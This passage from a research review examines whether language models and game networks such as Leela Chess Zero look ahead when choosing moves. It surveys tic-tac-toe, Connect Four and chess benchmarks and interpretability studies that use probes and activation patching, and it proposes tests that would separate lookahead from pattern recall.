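4. X completes the other.

O has to look two plies ahead to see the fork appear and four to see the game end. The right move is a side square such as B, which threatens to win at H. X has to block there, and X's block creates only one threat. The game is then a draw.

The simple rule "prefer corners to sides" gives a losing move here. So does "occupy the square where the opponent could fork", because X can fork at either C or G and O can take only one. The right move follows from a more specific rule, that O should play a side if it holds the centre and X holds opposite corners. Guides to the game often give this advice, so a model could find the move by recalling it.

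### A Connect Four threat that has to wait

In Connect Four, a disc falls to the lowest empty square in its column. These are the bottom three rows of a board with O to move:

```
3  . . . O . . .
2  . O X X X . .
1  . X O X O . .
   a b c d e f g
```

In a Connect Four position, X has three in a row on c2, d2 and e2, and a disc on f2 would win. In tic-tac-toe, O would have to block at once. In Connect Four, O can't reach f2 yet, because a disc dropped into column f lands on f1. X would then drop a disc on top of it and win. O needs to look two plies ahead to see that column f loses, and any other column avoids an immediate loss.

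X can't use the threat yet either, because if X plays f1, O blocks at f2. Both players therefore avoid the column until the rest of the board fills up and one of them has to play there. Calculating who that will be can require looking more than twenty plies ahead, although experienced players use counting rules instead.

### The tests closest to immediate answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) tested four OpenAI chat models against an opponent that moved at random. The models moved first, giving a row and a column in tic-tac-toe and a column number in Connect Four. None of them has a separate reasoning stage, so they probably wrote little or nothing before each move, but the setup does not guarantee this. The table gives the share of games won at two temperatures.

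| Model | Tic-tac-toe, temperature 0 | Tic-tac-toe, 0.5 | Connect Four, temperature 0 | Connect Four, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 24% | 64% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 92% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 59% | 75% | 79% |

Perfect play would win 99.6% of the tic-tac-toe games. If both sides move at random, the first player wins about 58%, so GPT-3.5 did worse than a random player, partly because of illegal moves. GPT-4o's 92% is the best result in the table. Its much lower score at temperature 0 probably reflects a few mistakes repeated in game after game.

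The Connect Four scores look better, but a player could get them without looking at the board. Carvalho and colleagues found that the models preferred the middle column, even when it was full. Suppose a player always drops its disc there. The random opponent stays out of that column for its first three replies with probability (6/7)^3, or 63%, and the player then has four discs stacked up. If the opponent's first reply lands in the middle, there is still room for four discs above it, which adds another 9%:

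```
(6/7)^3 + (1/7) × (6/7)^3 ≈ 0.72
```

This rule therefore wins about 72% of games. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and temperature that Carvalho and colleagues tested, the model won between 64% and 80% of games. If each figure comes from 100 games, as the whole-number percentages suggest, all 15 are close enough to 72% for chance to explain any difference. The results are therefore no evidence that the models noticed threats or gravity.

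In a cleaner test, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (*When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on tic-tac-toe positions paired with a correct move and no reasoning, so that it learned to answer with only a move. Its accuracy rose substantially, but less on new positions than on those in its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorized the answers.

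Sha and colleagues tested the original Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off, but the prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so this is a less clear test of play without reasoning. Thinking mode substantially improved accuracy in ordinary tic-tac-toe, but made little difference or reduced it in three unfamiliar variants.

### SPIN-Bench

Yao and colleagues told models to reason step by step and gave them a list of the legal moves, so their results don't measure play without reasoning. Against a perfect tic-tac-toe player, the draw rate ranged from 90% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to zero for GPT-4o. Every model lost all its games of Connect Four and chess.

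The illegal-move rates below are illegal moves as a share of the model's turns. (The paper labels them as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions, so they are converted here.)

| Model | Draws with the tic-tac-toe solver | Illegal, tic-tac-toe | Illegal, Connect Four | Illegal, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
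| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 50% | 22.3% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Following the rules and choosing good moves are different skills. Llama 3.3 almost never made an illegal move in tic-tac-toe but lost every game to the solver, while Claude 3.5 Haiku made many illegal moves and drew half its games. Haiku could draw despite its illegal moves because each model had up to ten retries.

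Yao and colleagues conclude that illegal moves become more common as games become more complex. Their data only partly support this, since seven of the 14 models made illegal moves more often in tic-tac-toe than in chess, and all 14 made them more often in tic-tac-toe than in Connect Four. Yao and colleagues suggest that giving two coordinates is harder for models than giving one. A simpler explanation is that tic-tac-toe squares fill up quickly, whereas a Connect Four column stays open until it holds six discs, so a move chosen without regard to the board is much more likely to be illegal in tic-tac-toe.

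The Connect Four losses are weaker evidence of poor play than they seem, because a perfect opponent who moves first always wins. The models for which Yao and colleagues report move quality chose one of the solver's three best moves 70% to 87% of the time, compared with about 43% for picking one of the seven columns at random. These models evidently knew something about the game, but a single mistake can be enough to lose to a perfect opponent.

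The draw rates are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten games per model. GPT-4 Turbo drew 60% of its games against the solver and GPT-4o drew none, yet GPT-4o had the higher tic-tac-toe rating in games between the models.

Retries also help less if a model keeps giving the same answer. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) tested very small models in Connect Four positions. Of Qwen2.5-0.5B's failed moves, 96% were exact repeats of earlier failed moves. Banning repeats stopped SmolLM2-360M from giving the same answer again, but all its moves were still illegal. Neither model has a reasoning stage, though both could have written text before the move.

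### GTBench and direct prompting

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared direct prompts with prompts that asked for reasoning across ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, poker and negotiation. Each pairing played 50 matches, with each side going first in half. For board games, the score is the model's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of matches, so it runs from −1 to 1.

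Every model scored −1 in the board games against an opponent using Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many games, with or without a reasoning prompt. Taken literally, this score means the models lost every game of tic-tac-toe.

The comparison of prompts comes from matches against GPT-3.5 with a direct prompt, averaged over the games:

| Model | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
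|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.01 | −0.09 |

On average, across a set of games that also included card games and negotiation, asking for reasoning made little difference to the three stronger models and hurt the weakest. This average doesn't show that immediate answers are as good as reasoned ones at tic-tac-toe or Connect Four specifically. A "direct" reply could also run to 1,024 tokens, so a model might have reasoned without being asked. And the models predate the training methods that made written reasoning so useful in chess.

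### Recent models with long reasoning

Rada and Lisý tested much newer models at high reasoning effort. Against a perfect tic-tac-toe opponent, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games, GPT-5.4 drew 96, and GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, drew 91. GPT-5 nano, a small model, drew only 76.

Connect Four was much harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a random opponent. Each won none of ten against a strong but imperfect tree-search program that simulated 5,000 games per move, and they lasted only 6 to 14 of their own moves on average. Since they lost this quickly with long reasoning, they would probably not do better with immediate answers, but nobody has published that comparison.

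Rada and Lisý also disguised tic-tac-toe as a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, every winning trio is a line, so the game is the same as tic-tac-toe. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number and raised the target to 30. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still chose a perfect move 99% of the time in this version, although only 26% of its reasoning summaries named tic-tac-toe. GPT-5 nano's rate of perfect moves fell from 88% to 79%.

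These results suggest that some models can work out good moves without recognizing the game. Testing immediate answers with the same disguise would be informative, because the disguise removes the familiar grid without changing the number of plies.

### Why chess knowledge may not carry over

GPT-4o could solve half of Kagi's chess puzzles but could not draw a game of tic-tac-toe against the solver, even with written reasoning. This is likely because the training data include many chess games, whereas few people write down their tic-tac-toe games. The data probably contain far more advice about tic-tac-toe than records of play, and advice doesn't train a model to continue a game the way chess games in PGN do.

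Tic-tac-toe also has no standard notation. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of tic-tac-toe puzzles and variants, labels the squares A to I. *LLMArena* (2024) uses pairs such as (1, 3), in which x is the row and y the column. A model that followed the usual graph convention, in which x runs across the page, would mark the wrong square. A model may not be able to apply much of what it learns from one notation to another.

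Writing the grid as text adds another difficulty, because three marks in a column or on a diagonal have other squares between them, unlike three in a row. In Connect Four, a disc and the one below it are seven squares apart in the text. A transformer can learn these relationships, as it does with FEN, but it needs examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (Topsakal, Edell and Harper, 2024) tested models with the board given as a list of moves, a text drawing or an image, and found that results varied significantly between formats.

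### Wins, blocks and forks

Sorting positions by the kind of move they require gives a rough scale of lookahead:

| Task | What a player who calculates must see | Plies |
|---|---|---|
| Take a win | own winning move | 1 |
| Block a win | own move elsewhere, opponent's winning move | 2 |
| Make a fork | own fork, opponent's block, own winning move | 3 |
| Prevent a fork | own move, opponent's fork, own block, opponent's winning move | 4 |

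The best evidence on this scale comes from models that reasoned at length. Mishra and colleagues gave reasoning models 412 questions about ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. In three of the four games, the models did best on wins, worse on blocks and worst on forks. In the fourth, played on the corners of two cubes, they did about equally badly on all three kinds of question. DeepSeek-R1 got 88.9% of the ordinary tic-tac-toe questions right and o3-mini got 79.6%. Guessing would get about 20% to 25% right on questions with only one correct move.

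Limited lookahead would produce this order, but so could familiarity, because every decisive game ends with a completed line, whereas forks are rarer and come in more shapes. The models could also write thousands of tokens, so the limit on a single forward pass can't explain their trouble with forks.

A correct move doesn't show that the model identified the fork, either. In one question, Bob holds B and G, Alice holds A, C and D, and it is Bob's turn. Playing H wins because it threatens both E and I. Most models chose E, which only draws. A model called LIMO chose H, but in its written analysis Alice blocks at I and Bob then plays F for a draw, even though he could win by playing E.

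The answer key can also penalize a model for looking further ahead. In another question, Alice holds A and H, Bob holds B and C, and Alice is to move. The key accepts only G and I, which each create two threats immediately, but D also wins in five plies. Bob has to block at G, Alice has to stop Bob's new threat by taking E, and this gives her two threats, at F and I.

Models also miss shorter lines. Duan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reason in several games and classed a third of its mistakes as failures to recognize an immediate win or loss. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) shows a tic-tac-toe game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has no separate reasoning stage, overlooked an immediate win. Even with a prompt that Sha and colleagues improved using an automated method, the original Qwen3-8B played much worse than a program that only takes immediate wins and blocks immediate losses.

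None of these studies reports wins, blocks and forks separately for models known to have answered immediately. Such a test would be easy to run. With squares labelled A to I, a move is usually a single token, so the model would have to choose it in one forward pass after reading the prompt. A tester could cover every unfinished position, check that the model used no reasoning tokens, and repeat the test with the number game to see how much of the accuracy depends on the familiar grid.

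## What lookahead inside a network looks like, and whether play can reveal it

Even perfect play without written reasoning would not show how a model finds its moves. Researchers have therefore examined the internal workings of networks as they choose a move, nearly always networks trained only on data from one board game. This work gives the best evidence of what a transformer can do in one forward pass, but a model for which chess was a small part of the training text may work differently.

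### Grandmaster ratings without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network with 270 million parameters that does no search. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning with each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates.

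During a game, a program gives the network the position with each legal move in turn, then plays the move with the highest estimate. Choosing among 30 legal moves takes 30 passes, and the network doesn't have to work out which moves are legal. A language model that answers at once has neither advantage. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks, with 9 million parameters, to predict Stockfish's move in a single pass. These solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that scored each move. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides about 30 examples for scoring moves but only one for predicting the best move.

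The large network's rating also needs qualification, because it was only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Unlike people, who often resign lost positions, programs play on, and they may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Stockfish also helped the network finish won games by choosing among the five best moves when all of them had an estimated winning chance above 99%. On the same scale, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1755 against programs, roughly 540 points lower than the network.

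Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so recall can't explain the network's high puzzle score. Ruoss and colleagues describe the network as an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm. It does approximate the results of that search, but any method that gives similar numbers would do the same. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed, because extra layers might let a network carry out more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers help up to a point, but they would also help a network that combines many patterns.

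### A board recovered from game records

Karvonen's small chess network was trained only on game records. To read the board from its activations, Karvonen trained one probe for each square. Each probe multiplies the activations by a table of weights and gives a probability for each of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The best set of probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The figure for a network with random weights was 74.7%, which is high because many squares are usually empty.

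A complex probe may compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for the probes in an earlier study of the board game Othello. Karvonen's probes are much simpler, and he also tested whether the network used the board information. He picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network relied on its internal board, it should then play as if the piece were gone.

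With the edit, the network mostly played as if the piece were gone. Of its moves, 92.0% would have been legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. The edit also blurred the network's representation of nearby pieces.

Adding the adjustment for player skill helped the network after random openings, and subtracting it in ordinary games cut the network's score against Stockfish's weakest level from 69.6% to 11.9%. The probes for skill were most accurate at the last layer, while the probes for the board were most accurate at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board state and some candidate moves, and that its estimate of skill then influences which move it plays.

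All of this is about the current position. Karvonen's network shows that learning to predict game text can produce an internal board, but he did not look for future moves in it, so his results don't settle whether the same training can also produce lookahead.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues looked for representations of future moves in Leela Chess Zero. They studied the network that proposes moves, without the search program that normally runs with it. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers know where to look for information about a square.

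The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. These are plies one, two and three of the solution. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the network should contain information about the rook's later move to h4, and removing that information should make the knight move less likely.

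The main method is activation patching. Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as a missing piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed copy. They measured the effect in log odds, where p is the probability that Leela gives the correct move:

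```
log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

p = 0.50               log odds = 0
after a fall of 1.88   p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13
```

At layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role reduced them by only 0.55. The third-ply square is empty or holds an enemy piece when Leela chooses its move, so its importance is hard to explain without reference to future moves.

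Two more experiments traced how the information travels. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that copies information from one token to another. One head in layer 12 often copies from the third-ply square to the first-ply square. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads copy information along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from copying information out of the third-ply square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

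A probe given the first move predicted the square of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This gap is weaker evidence of lookahead than it looks, because the follow-up to a puzzle's first move may be easy to guess from the board, and a network with random weights offers little help with guessing.

Razlighi and colleagues used a better control for their image generators. They compared probes on the network's activations with probes given a description of the board and the true first move. The activation probes still predicted both the opponent's reply and the follow-up more accurately. Activations from before the chess training did only about as well as the board description, so the network had learned the extra information from chess. This test shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues' patching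 does show that Leela uses such information, so the case for lookahead in Leela doesn't depend on the 92%.

The result applies to positions chosen to need lookahead, many of which involve sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere.

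### How far ahead it reaches

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer solutions. Probes could still find some information about the seventh ply, the player's fourth move, but their accuracy was low by that point. Cruz puts the limit of Leela's lookahead at about that distance.

The reach of the lookahead also depends on where the pieces land. Patching the fifth-ply square had a strong effect when the opponent had answered each of the player's two earlier moves by capturing the piece that had just moved. It had hardly any effect when the fifth ply was a capture on the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head that links the third ply to the first also responds to similar arrangements later in a solution, so Leela seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances.

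Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disrupting the third ply of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line at a time, so this is the first evidence that Leela compares lines.

The evidence for lookahead is weakest for the opponent's moves. Probes can find them, but patching their squares alone had little effect in either study. Leela might have learned to link its own first and third moves without considering the reply in between, as a player who calculates would. Jenner and colleagues suggest an explanation less damaging to the case for lookahead, which is that the reply in such puzzles is usually obvious.

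Cruz concedes that the results can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Even if Leela learned its lookahead as a set of patterns, it is still looking ahead if it represents the follow-up and uses it to choose the move. It is unclear whether it could do the same for a combination unlike any in its training. Networks of this kind also contain many ordinary patterns. *Chessformer* (2026) found that Maia-3, a recent member of the Maia family, has many internal features that respond to tactics such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved. Such features could support strong play with or without lookahead.

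### When lookahead loses to habit

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that a network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. The paper applies Leela's output stage to earlier layers to find the move Leela would play if it stopped there. Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, from a rating of 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5. It reaches only 1082 after layer 10, then jumps to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after the last layer.

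In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer of Leela preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The patching and attention experiments gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, and a probe could still find the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate. Leela usually chose a quiet move over the winning sacrifice or check.

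The proposed cause is a learned preference for safety in the late layers. To test this, the researchers adjusted the activations so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong, and its success rate on an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. But with the same adjustment, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the gain probably comes from a general push towards attacking moves, which puzzles reward.

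If a language model misses a mate in two, that is weak evidence that its network can't look two or three plies ahead, because something other than lookahead may have determined its move.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

Large language models typically have many more layers than Leela's 15, so the number of layers doesn't rule out lookahead in an immediate answer. Training is a bigger difference. Leela was trained to match moves that a search program had chosen, which trained it directly to predict the results of lookahead. A language model learns chess mostly from human games, and it also has to learn to predict the rest of its training text.

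General-purpose models can learn strong immediate play if trained for it. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters on chess positions and Stockfish's preferred moves. Its share of best moves rose from about 0.6% to 58%, and 99.91% of its answers were legal. They estimate its rating at 2630 from games against Stockfish at reduced levels, so the estimate depends on the ratings assigned to those levels. The prompt listed the legal moves, but 58% is still far above what the chat models in earlier sections achieved without such training. Junkin and Nathanson did not examine how the model chooses its moves.

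Some evidence that language models plan without writing the plan out comes from ordinary text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and smaller models did worse. Suppressing the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so the model was using those features.

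The planned word is only one step away, though. The larger models rhymed more than half the time when writing rhyming couplets, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that a planned rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. They cite earlier work that did find this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Planning to end a line with "rabbit" before writing the rest of it resembles choosing a sacrifice because of the mate that follows, although in chess an opponent can interfere with the plan.

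The closest board-game study is *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), which examined three small Qwen and Llama models playing tic-tac-toe. Reinforcement learning raised the best model's rate of perfect moves from 8.0% to 75.6%. Probes of the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, identified perfectly whose turn it was. They were much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as a forced win or the need to block. They scored 0.69 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and reinforcement learning did not change the score.

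This suggests that the models had worked out little of the strategy by the end of the prompt. But they wrote out reasoning before answering, so they didn't need to finish that early. A model trained to answer immediately might finish by then. The probes also looked for general categories, and representing that a forced win exists is different from representing the particular move that completes it.

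Nagar and Tan also used patching on 100 pairs of boards with different best moves, transferring the activations at the answer from one board to the other. When they did this at layer 25 of 28, the model played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the transfer. The same transfer at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. By layer 25 the activations may hold little more than the chosen move, so the experiment shows where the decision ends up but not how the model reached it.

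No published study seems to have shown whether a general-purpose model represents future moves when it answers a chess or Connect Four position immediately. Work on other strategic tasks has the same gap. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses probes to read what a language model has inferred about hidden facts in the present situation just before it acts, but does not probe for future moves.

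### What a score can establish

Suppose two networks choose the same move in every position of a test. One looks ahead, representing the opponent's reply and its own follow-up. The other relies on stored judgement, meaning recalled moves and learned patterns that refer only to the current board. Both get the same score, because the score depends only on which moves they choose and not on how they compute them. The score therefore can't show which network looks ahead.

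A test can still shift the balance between the two explanations if they predict different results. In terms of odds:

```
new odds of lookahead = old odds × P(result | lookahead) / P(result | stored judgement)
```

For most existing scores, nobody can put useful numbers into the fraction. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of its puzzles, but neither explanation predicts a particular score. Tang's puzzle network and Stockfish's weakest level scored similarly on the same mate puzzles, although only Stockfish is known to have searched.

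Suppose that a network that looks ahead would respond correctly to 80% of a set of altered positions, and one that relies on stored judgement to 40%. Each correct response would double the odds of lookahead, and each wrong one would cut them to a third. The 40% is hard to justify, because stored judgement covers everything from "take the most valuable piece" to thousands of finely weighted patterns, and a critic can always propose a more detailed pattern. Behavioural tests can make stored judgement a steadily less plausible explanation, but they can't exclude it.

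### "Several moves ahead" or no lookahead at all

Within days of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's release, people disagreed about whether it looked ahead. One user on X, who had repeated Slatton's result, wrote that the model was "calculating successfully *several moves ahead*", noting that it could suggest good moves for the opponent and find good answers to them. Carlini wrote that it was "not doing any lookahead it's just predicting the next word".

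The user's evidence included two wins against weakened versions of Stockfish. Late in one, the model had pawns on a7 and h7, each one step from promotion, and Black's rook on a8 was holding back both. The model played 52. Rg8. If Black's rook had captured on g8, the h-pawn would have recaptured and promoted to a queen. Black took the pawn on a7 instead, and the h-pawn became a queen.

The move works because of what happens two plies later, so a player who calculates would choose it. But it is also a standard endgame technique that appears in many game records, so choosing it does not show that the model looked ahead. The model's ability to suggest good replies does not show that it considered them earlier either, because it runs again on a longer record after each move and can judge the new position from scratch. The games support the claim that the model often played good moves in unfamiliar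 positions, but not the claim that it calculated them.

Carlini's remark is right about the setup, since no program searched through moves for the model, but the network itself could still look ahead. The model learned to predict the next word, and working out what a strong player saw may help it predict that player's move more accurately. The remark is also in tension with Carlini's view that even legal moves take some thinking ahead.

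Neither side could examine the model's activations, and Leela's lookahead only makes the user's view somewhat more plausible than it seemed in 2023.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Comparing puzzles by solution length separates the explanations only if the patterns are equally familiar at every length. A tester could collect puzzles with the same theme, material and kind of first move, and count how often each pattern occurs in public game records. Each puzzle would be paired with one in which the same tempting first move fails. If the model can look ahead only three plies, it should distinguish the two puzzles when the difference appears by the third ply and do no better than chance when it appears later. Accuracy might drop gradually, as it did in Leela, so the test needs several solution lengths and many puzzles of each length.

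Another approach is to change one detail of a position that matters only later in the line. In the mate in two from the section on puzzles, Black gives up the queen on c1 and then mates with the rook on e1. If White's queen is on b4 instead of d4, the first capture looks just as attractive, because the white king is still trapped behind its pawns. But the capture now fails on the fourth ply, because after 22...Qxc1+ 23. Bxc1 Re1+ White's queen can take the rook. Black has then lost a queen and a rook for one rook.

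A model should get credit only if it handles both versions correctly. A model that always captures on c1 would get half the positions right but none of the pairs. Passing one pair proves little, because a network could have learned to check whether the mating square has a defender. Passing hundreds of pairs, with details that matter in different ways and at different depths, would make that explanation much less plausible.

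Intervening on the network would be stronger evidence than any set of moves. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about a plan that a probe can find from information that actually affects the output, and a convincing test needs both. For chess it could run as follows:

1. Pair positions that are nearly identical but have different winning follow-ups, and therefore different first moves.
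2. Train a probe to find the follow-up in the model's activations, and check that it beats a probe given the board and the true first move.
3. Change the activations so that they represent the other follow-up, and leave the prompt as it is.
4. See whether the model switches to the first move that fits, and whether random changes of the same size fail to produce the switch.

The edit might raise the probability of the other first move only because the two moves often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen faced the same problem with "an" and "accountant". When they boosted the features for the planned word while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it had passed through those other features. A chess experiment could use the same control.

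The methods used on Leela would need some adaptation for language models. A language model reading a game record has no token for the square h4, so researchers would have to find directions in the activations, as Karvonen did for pieces. The Llama model that Junkin and Nathanson trained is more convenient because it has a token for each square. It reads one character at a time from a version of FEN in which every empty square has its own character. But it reads from left to right, so the tokens for Black's back row can't contain information about White's pieces further down the board.

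Karvonen's network would be a good place to start, because it is small and its board representation is already known. Finding lookahead there would show that a network can learn it by predicting game records, without being trained by a search program.
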